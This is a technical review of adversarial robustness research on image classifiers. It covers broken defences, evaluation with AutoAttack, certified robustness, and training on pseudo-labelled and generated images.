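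SSAT scored 51.46% under PGD but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. Anyone who had tested it only with PGD would have overestimated its robustness and ranked it well above plain PGD training.

All these figures apply to the kind of attack used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says the main weaknesses of adversarial training include its failure to carry over to other threat models and its cost for large models. Talluri cites a test of 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging type for each network, accuracy was lower than random guessing.

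### How misleading gradients deceive a test

PGD uses the gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defence can defeat PGD by making the gradient unhelpful, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Defensive distillation, an early and widely cited defence, did this by accident. One network labels the training images with probabilities, and a second network learns from those labels. The second network's scores are divided by a large constant during training but not when the network is in use, so they become many times larger.

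Large scores are a problem because of how the usual loss depends on them. With Z for the scores and p for the probabilities that the network computes from them, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x Z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x Z_i$$

If the correct class's score leads by 200, the probability of any other class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds it to zero, so p_y becomes exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. PGD then has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by 100 would reduce the lead to 2 and restore the gradient without changing any label. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016 with attacks that work on the scores directly.

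Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured the effect on another CIFAR-10 network. An improved PGD attack with the usual loss left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, close to its 81.30% accuracy on unperturbed images. The same attack reduced accuracy to 41.16% when it used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores.

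In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the defenders had set.

In some of these defences the gradient was missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, fell from a reported 50% to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy from a reported 80% to 30%.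 Adversarial training without the encoding did better than this, probably because the combined network had trained only against a weak attack.

Other defences made the gradient random. One resized each image by a random amount and padded it before classification. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a broader one computationally impossible. An attacker can get round the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws r:

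$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x),y\big)$$

The resulting change works for most draws, including ones the attacker has not seen. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

The same two techniques defeated a group of input transformations, which are meant to remove an attack's changes from an image before it reaches the classifier. These included cropping, JPEG compression, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. The best had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, but the new attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%.

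Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient is misleading, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, an attacker with less knowledge beating one with more, or an attack failing even when it can change the input without limit. The original results for thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Attacks transferred from a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

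### Detectors

Attackers can also fool detectors that try to recognise and reject altered inputs, even though detecting these inputs seems easier than labelling them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detection methods with attacks designed for them.

One way to evade a detector is to imitate a real image of another class. To disguise a cat as a dog, the attacker alters the cat picture until it produces the same activity in one of the network's inner layers as a real dog picture. A detector that looks for unusual activity in that layer then finds none. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found this effective against many detectors in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

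Attackers can evade some detectors with even less effort. Athalye and colleagues studied one that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. It missed adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker had made them without knowing the detector existed.

### Why testing against adaptive attacks was still not enough

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. The team still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences it selected from leading conferences.

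The successful attacks needed no new techniques. They were usually simpler than the ones in the papers that proposed the defences, and mostly consisted of plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, aimed at the one or two components that the defence depended on. Many defenders had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to their own, or had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Several defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

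Tramèr and colleagues report every defence they initially selected and deny choosing by result, although a critic could say they chose defences they expected to break. They also leave open whether some of the underlying ideas could improve robustness if tested properly. Their main conclusion is that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences.

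### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning it. AutoAttack, their answer, runs four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled.
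2. The same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries, tries random changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The loss in the second attack is a variant of

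$$-\,\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally and the loss stays the same, so the trick behind defensive distillation no longer works.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 published networks that involved no randomness. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and a TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%. Five CIFAR-10 networks with reported accuracies between 57% and 69%, higher than either of those two, fell to between 27% and 37%.

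Even AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output changes abruptly when the input changes slightly. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. FAB did not fool the network on any additional images, but Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, then restarted Square Attack 30 times and reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now displays a warning when Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

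RobustBench's entry rules are also meant to exclude defences that only interfere with the test. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, always return the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Entrants must describe their method in a public paper and share the trained network, which the organisers test themselves. Entries without a shared network can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

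These rules exclude some defences that might be sound, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge. They also limit what the leaderboard can show about generative models, because the leaderboard accepts networks trained on generated images but not systems that run a random generator on each incoming image.

### Measuring the smallest successful change

RobustBench ranks networks at one budget, and the order can change at a different budget. Suppose an attacker needs changes of 3, 9, 9, 9 and 9 steps out of 255 to fool network A on five images, and 6, 7, 12, 14 and 15 steps to fool network B. At a budget of 8, network A classifies four images correctly and network B classifies three. At a budget of 10, network A classifies none correctly, while network B still classifies three.

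Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose recording the smallest successful change to each image, which gives the robust accuracy for every limit on the size of the change. They run several attacks and keep the smallest change any of them finds. Their algorithm divides a limited number of queries among the attacks by repeatedly giving more to the one expected to improve the result most per extra query. They score a set of attacks by how close its curve of robust accuracy against change size comes to the best curve the whole pool can produce.

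They tested their method on 13 networks that they had not used to build the sets. By this score, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them for L2 attacks, using at most 4,000 queries, and on up to 10 for L-infinity attacks. They also found that rankings depend heavily on the budget. With L2 budgets other than the official one, 17 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places. The result is only an upper bound, since an attack outside the pool could give a lower value.

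### Randomized smoothing

If a defence is proven robust, new attacks of the kind the proof covers cannot break it. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, is the best-known way to prove robustness for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. No change with an L2 length below R can then alter the result, where

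$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If we know only that the other labels share the remaining probability, then p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, a change of length r lowers the winner's probability to

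$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

If σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of length 0.2 could reduce the winning class's probability to no lower than 0.69, so that class would still win. Certifying the usual L2 limit of 0.5 with the same noise would require a p_A of 0.977.

The program has to estimate p_A by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty. Sampling also limits how large the radius can be. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 when σ = 0.25. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so this certificate would not cover them all. More noise would raise the limit, but covering all of them would require a σ of about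 0.46, almost half the full range of a pixel, and noise that strong lowers the network's accuracy.

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same under small changes to one input, but not that the label is correct. The Shadow Attack, which *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites as a break of certified defences, exploits this. It alters an image by more than the certified radius, in a way that is hard to see, and searches for a version with a wrong label and a large certified radius of its own. The guarantee still holds, but a user who takes the certificate as evidence that the image is genuine will be misled.

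Certificates are most informative when they come close to what attacks achieve. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a different certification method proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%. No later attack within that budget can lower the second figure by more than 0.64 percentage points. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, and in 2026 *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* still describes certified defences as either slow to run or less robust in tests than adversarially trained networks.

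### Generators that clean the input

Researchers used generative models as filters for attacked images before these models became a major source of training images. They reasoned that an attacked image is slightly unrealistic, so a model trained on realistic images should be able to repair it.

Defense-GAN uses a GAN whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. For each input x, it searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, and passes G(z) to the classifier in place of x. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's outputs on MNIST and found images close to the original digit that the classifier got wrong. With a perfect search, Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, and accuracy would be 0%. The actual search is imperfect and alters some of them, so a second attack lowered accuracy only to 55%. The remaining protection therefore came from errors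 in the search, and a better search could remove it.

PixelDefend applied the same reasoning to CIFAR-10. It adjusts each input, within the budget, to make it more probable under a generative model. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network added no robustness.

Diffusion purification revived the idea in 2022. It adds noise to the input, as in the early steps of diffusion training, and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063. If the noising formula's factor ᾱ is 0.9, the attack shrinks to 0.06 while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much. The noise hides the attack in any single pixel, but some of the attack's effect can survive across many pixels,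 because the attacker's changes all push in a chosen direction while random noise mostly cancels out.

Purification is hard to test because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps and the result differs on every run. Early tests approximated the gradient and tried each attacked image only once. Talluri summarises 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues in which purification failed once they computed the gradient correctly and sampled the randomness properly. It still failed when they took a majority vote over several purified copies, and a second group independently confirmed the results.

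The number of tries matters a lot for a randomised defence. If purification fails on a certain attacked image one time in ten, a test with a single try will usually count that image as safe. An attacker who can submit it 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting through at least once.

### Generators that do the classifying

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier. If it accepts a class as an input, a program can add noise to an image, ask the model to predict the noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest average error:

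$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2$$

In effect, the program picks the label that best helps the model restore the picture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that these classifiers have real robustness and that researchers have combined them with randomized smoothing to obtain robustness certificates. Some caution is warranted because the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke included an older type of generative classifier.

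The more immediate obstacle is the amount of computation required. With 100 noise samples per class, classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 1,000 runs of the diffusion model, and classifying one ImageNet image, with 1,000 possible classes, takes 100,000, while an ordinary classifier needs only one run. This has kept researchers from testing the method fully on ImageNet. A thorough attack requires far more computation because it has to classify the image many times.

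It takes less compute to run the diffusion model once and train a simple classifier on its internal activations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* tested this on CIFAR-10, holding the noise fixed so that randomness could not inflate the measured robustness. The classifier resisted very small changes better than an ordinary network, but against larger changes it was much less robust than adversarially trained networks.

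## 2018 to 2020: why robust classifiers need more training data

Adversarial training works far better on the images a network has trained on than on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that resisted attacks on almost every training image. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 training images were too few for robustness, and they proved that in a simplified problem robustness takes more examples than accuracy.

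### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

The simplified problem has two classes, +1 and −1. Each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. An example x with label y is the centre of its class plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here g is standard Gaussian noise, independent in every coordinate. The centre has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise level σ can be several times larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4). Each coordinate therefore contains very little information about the label, but all of them together contain a lot.

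θ is unknown, but one labelled example (x, y) gives the estimate w = yx. The classifier then labels each new input by the sign of its weighted sum, using w as the weights. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier is right at least 99% of the time if σ is within the limit.

As with any linear classifier, an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of the weight vector w is noise from the single training example. This noise does little harm on ordinary inputs because it mostly cancels out, but an attacker can change every coordinate in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects of the noise add up.

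Suppose d is 3,072, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 4 and ε is 0.5. The score of a new example in the +1 class averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 940, so fewer than one example in 1,000 scores below zero. The attack lowers the score by about 5,050, which flips the classification of about 98% of examples. If the learner averages 16 labelled examples instead of one, the noise in each weight drops from 4 to 1. The attack now lowers the score by only about 1,790, the standard deviation shrinks to about 320, and almost no attack succeeds.

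In general, averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attack's effect on the score is then roughly εdσ/√n, and it has to stay below the average score of d:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d\, \sigma}{\sqrt n} < d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

The last step holds because σ² can be as large as a constant times √d. So one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the dimension.

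Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error of almost one half, which is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

The proof draws θ at random, so the learner knows only what the examples reveal about it. After n examples, the learner's best guess for θ is some point z. As far as the learner can tell, the next +1 example will come from a cloud around z and the next −1 example from an equally wide cloud around −z. The attacker subtracts z from the +1 example and adds z to the −1 example, which centres both clouds on zero and makes them indistinguishable.

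The attacker can do this only if no coordinate of z exceeds ε. With few examples, the learner can make only a cautious estimate, so z is small and the attack stays within this limit. The logarithm appears because the largest of the d coordinates is somewhat bigger than a typical one. The same change works against every learning algorithm, so the attacker does not need to know which one the learner used.

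### What the theorem implies for real images

The square root of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions is about 55. For ImageNet's roughly 150,000 dimensions it is about 387, so at the same budget and noise constant the data requirement would be seven times larger. Schmidt and colleagues leave the constants in their bounds unspecified, so the 55 shows only how the requirement grows with dimension. It does not mean that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times its 50,000 images.

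Robustness could also take less training data on real images than on the theorem's round clouds. The noise in real images may be smaller than the theorem assumes. Image networks also have a useful assumption built into their design, that nearby pixels belong together, whereas the learner in the theorem has no such built-in advantage.

Schmidt and colleagues used a second problem, in which every coordinate is either 1 or −1, to show how much the type of data matters. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of digits it needed. The same layer made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

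Clean and robust accuracy also don't conflict in the cloud model, because any classifier that is accurate enough is robust. But robust networks on CIFAR-10 usually lose some clean accuracy, so a lack of data may not be their only problem.

The experiments are broadly consistent with the theorem. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training images. As the SVHN subsets grew, clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did.

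### Robust overfitting

A network trained for a long time on too few images should memorise them. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In ordinary training it does surprisingly little damage, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

They trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD and cut the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut. It then declined for the rest of the run and ended at 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

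| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

They recommended early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from the point in training when it was most robust. Using the test set to choose that point would inflate the measured robustness, so they chose it with 1,000 images held out from the training set. A ResNet-18 chosen this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% of the version that did best on the test set.

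Early stopping also changed how researchers saw earlier progress. The published TRADES result of 56.6% came from a network whose training was stopped early, and it dropped to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping did about as well as TRADES. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) later tested both methods with early stopping and stronger attacks, and TRADES scored about one point higher.

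Rice and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by penalizing large parameters, blanking out patches of the images, and blending pairs of images, but none of these usual remedies beat early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. The only addition that clearly helped was more images. With 500,000 extra images and early stopping, the ResNet-18 reached 59.8% robust accuracy. Late in that run, its robust accuracy fluctuated a lot but did not show the usual steady decline.

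### Why the extra images need no labels

Collecting images is much cheaper than paying people to label them. In 2019, several groups independently found that adversarial training can use unlabelled images almost as well as labelled ones. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same idea as the second term of TRADES, that a network can learn to keep its output steady around an image without knowing the label. CIFAR-10's labelled images are also enough to train an accurate, though not robust, classifier, which can then label the unlabelled images.

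Their procedure, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way. Theirs was 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets. Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss and filled half of each batch with original images, so that the far more numerous extra images did not swamp them.

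They also analysed this procedure in the cloud model. The learner estimates θ from a few labelled examples, uses the estimate to label many more, and averages those. If γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones, the new estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \gamma\,\theta + \text{averaged noise}$$

If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, γ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The estimate is then a third of its correct length but still points in the right direction, and only the direction matters for a linear classifier. The noise still shrinks as the learner adds examples, so about nine times as many images can offset the wrong labels.

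The pseudo-labels depend on the noise in the examples, but Carmon and colleagues show that this affects only one of the d directions, the one the first classifier uses. They conclude that the number of unlabelled examples needed grows at the same rate as the number of labelled ones would, although the constant in their bound is 72 times larger. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result, in which one labelled example is enough if the number of unlabelled ones is proportional to ε²√d. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reaches much the same conclusion for the cloud model.

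Experiments on images support this. SVHN comes with 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. Carmon and colleagues trained on the core set alone and got 75.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead added only another 0.4 percentage points.

Uesato and colleagues tested how inaccurate pseudo-labels can be before robustness suffers. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on 4,000 labelled and 16,000 pseudo-labelled images, using labelling classifiers with error rates from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed until the error rate reached about 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. Their explanation is that the extra images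 mainly train the network to keep its output steady, and a mislabelled image is still useful for that.

### Half a million images from the web

SVHN's extra images show the same kind of house numbers as the core set. For CIFAR-10, researchers had to find suitable extra images themselves, and they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of about 79 million results from image search engines, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection, so the format and source matched, but most of the other images showed none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

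Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with eleven classes, the usual ten plus "none of these". They removed images that closely resembled CIFAR-10 test images, because training on near-copies of the test set would have inflated the results. For each class, they then kept the 50,000 images the classifier was most confident about. Many of the images selected as frogs and deer showed something else.

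Even so, the 500,000 images helped a great deal. A network trained with them reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy against the strongest PGD attack that Carmon and colleagues tried. The same design trained with TRADES and early stopping on CIFAR-10 alone reached 84.5% and 54.1%. Both accuracies rose, whereas adjusting the TRADES loss raises one only by lowering the other. AutoAttack later reduced the robust accuracy of the network trained with the extra images to 59.53%.

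The gain depended on adversarial training. When Carmon and colleagues used the same images and pseudo-labels in ordinary training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was 0%. They also found that adding the images to training with randomized smoothing raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Certified accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of attack, so weak testing cannot explain this gain.

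Uesato and colleagues took images from the same collection but had less success with large numbers of them. Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later with Carmon's selection method and a different labelling classifier. The robust accuracies below should be compared only within a column, because the networks and attacks differ:

| Extra images | Uesato and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues |
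|---|---|---|
| None | 52.58% | 50.80% |
| 100,000 | 52.64% | not tested |
| 200,000 | 53.35% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 48.99% | 59.12% |
| 1 million | not tested | 58.89% |

In the first column, the result without extra images is for the published TRADES network. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop at 500,000 to images that did not belong to any of the ten classes. They may have had so many of these because they considered only images whose search keyword matched a CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues counted only about 590,000 images in the whole collection with a keyword that occurs in CIFAR-10. If the two keyword lists were similar, Uesato and colleagues had to accept almost every candidate to reach 500,000, whereas Carmon and colleagues chose from about 66 million images.

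The theory also predicts that irrelevant images increase the number of unlabelled examples a learner needs. In the cloud model, if only a share α of the unlabelled examples belongs to either class, the learner needs 1/α² times as many in total, or four times as many when half are irrelevant. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues still saw a clear improvement when half of the extra images were random.

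### The gap in 2020

By 2020 it was clear that extra images helped, but it was hard to tell from published results by how much, because the networks trained with them often differed in other ways. Gowal and colleagues made better comparisons by training more than 150 robust networks. With a standard design and plain PGD training, Carmon's 500,000 images raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. Each figure is an average over ten networks, with a spread of about a quarter of a percentage point. All of them used early stopping, so the images must have done more than prevent robust overfitting.

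They then combined everything that had worked: TRADES, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a 70-layer network with 267 million parameters. Under AutoAttack, the results with and without extra images were:

| Dataset and budget | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 57.20% | 65.88% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 74.50% | 80.53% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 30.03% | 36.88% |

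A second set of attacks lowered the 57.20% to 57.14%. The two networks also used different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, so the extra images alone do not explain the gap of almost nine points on the main benchmark. But the gap is close to the 7.6 points from the simpler comparison. Better training methods had raised both results by a similar amount without making the extra images less valuable.

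Training methods still mattered a lot. Without any extra images, the new network was more robust than four earlier ones that had used them.

### Why researchers lost their source of images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 after an audit by Prabhu and Birhane, who describe its offensive categories in *Large image datasets* (2020). Its labels came from WordNet, a large database of English words, and some were racist and misogynistic slurs. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) counts the images in these categories and notes that the labels remained uncensored until the dataset's withdrawal.

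The collection's size and tiny images made it convenient for CIFAR-10 research but impractical to clean. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that it was too large to check by hand, and that people often cannot tell what a picture shows at 32 by 32 pixels.

Researchers still used CIFAR-10, but its best source of additional images was no longer available. Generated images were an obvious substitute because a generator can produce any number of them at the right size without another web search, and the work on pseudo-labels suggested that imperfect labels would do little harm. However, a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no information beyond the same 50,000 images. The proofs by Carmon, Uesato and their colleagues assume that each extra example is a new, independent draw from the real data distribution, so they do not guarantee that generated images would help.

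## 2021: generated images made from the original training set

The cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues shows why images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 should add nothing. In the worked example with σ = 4, averaging 16 labelled examples left an error of about 1 in each coordinate of the centre. Suppose the learner now builds a generator by placing a cloud of the same width around this estimate, draws a million examples from it and averages them. The result is the old estimate plus a new error of about 0.004 in each coordinate, so the extra examples do nothing to reduce the original error.

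Yet in 2021 two groups, one at DeepMind and one led from Princeton, found that training on images from such generators made CIFAR-10 networks much more robust.

### From 50,000 images to a million

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, adapted the self-training procedure that Carmon and colleagues had used with web images:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training images. The classifier was 95.68% accurate on the test set.
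2. Sample images from the generator and label them with the classifier, until each of the ten classes has 100,000.
3. Train a new network adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

With g(x) for the ordinary classifier's label and G for the generator, step 3 solves

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\text{train}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,g(x))\Big]$$

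The training objective applies the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues to both original and generated images. The factor α is the share of original images in each batch, so α = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training and α = 0 uses only generated images. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss instead of the plain adversarial loss.

A standard run processes 20 million images, or 400 passes through the original 50,000. With α = 0.3 and a million generated images, each original appears about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times, so the network has much less opportunity to memorise individual images.

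### Blurry images that still helped

Before using a proper generator, Gowal and colleagues tried a very crude one. For each class, they compressed each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers, fitted a normal distribution to the results using their mean and covariance, drew random samples from it and converted them back into images. These images are extremely blurry, with an FID of 117.62.

They trained a 28-layer network with 36 million parameters, which reached 54.44% robust accuracy without extra images. Adding a million blurry images raised robust accuracy at every setting between 50% and 90% original images. The best setting, 80% original images, gave 55.37%, a gain of 0.93 percentage points. Robust accuracy dropped when less than 50% of the images were original.

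The gain is small and comes from the best of several settings. Results from ten networks trained without extra images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so a single comparison showing a gain of this size would be weak evidence. But the improvement was consistent across settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Measuring novelty and coverage

Gowal and colleagues thought that useful extra images should resemble real ones without copying the training images. FID does not penalise copying, so they compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images, measuring similarity with the same Inception network that FID uses.

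To measure novelty, the researchers found each generated image's nearest neighbour among the training images, test images and other generated images. If the generated images were indistinguishable from real ones, about a third of the neighbours would come from each group. If the generator copied its training data, nearly all the neighbours would be training images. To measure coverage, they counted how many different test images were the nearest test image to at least one generated image. Real training images cover 52.27% of the test set by this count, so a generator cannot be expected to do much better.

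They compared the blurry images with four trained generators. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and then decodes random codes into new images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are GANs, and DDPM is the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues. The robust accuracies are for the 28-layer network with the best mixture for each generator:

| Generator | Nearest neighbour in training set | In test set | Among generated images | Test set covered | FID | Robust accuracy |
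|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry images | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

For comparison, they also tested mixup, which blends two training images into one. The nearest neighbour was a training image for about 90% of the blended images and a test image for only 4%.

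StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but robust accuracy was 2.56 points lower with its images. The neighbour measures rank the two correctly, but the margins are too small to explain much of the gap. Gowal and colleagues suspect that StyleGAN2 slightly memorised its training set, because more of its images were closest to a training image than to a test image. The difference is 91 images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. Coverage is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. VDVAE covers almost three times as much of the test set as the blurry images, but its images helped by only 0.14 points more.

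The measures also depend on how researchers compare images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier preprint by the same team (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), used a different network to judge similarity and found that 58% of DDPM images were closest to another DDPM image. The later paper repeated the comparison with that network, after compressing its output, and got 42%. In the preprint, 41% of the web images that Carmon and colleagues had selected were closest to another web image, so even real extra images miss the ideal of one third.

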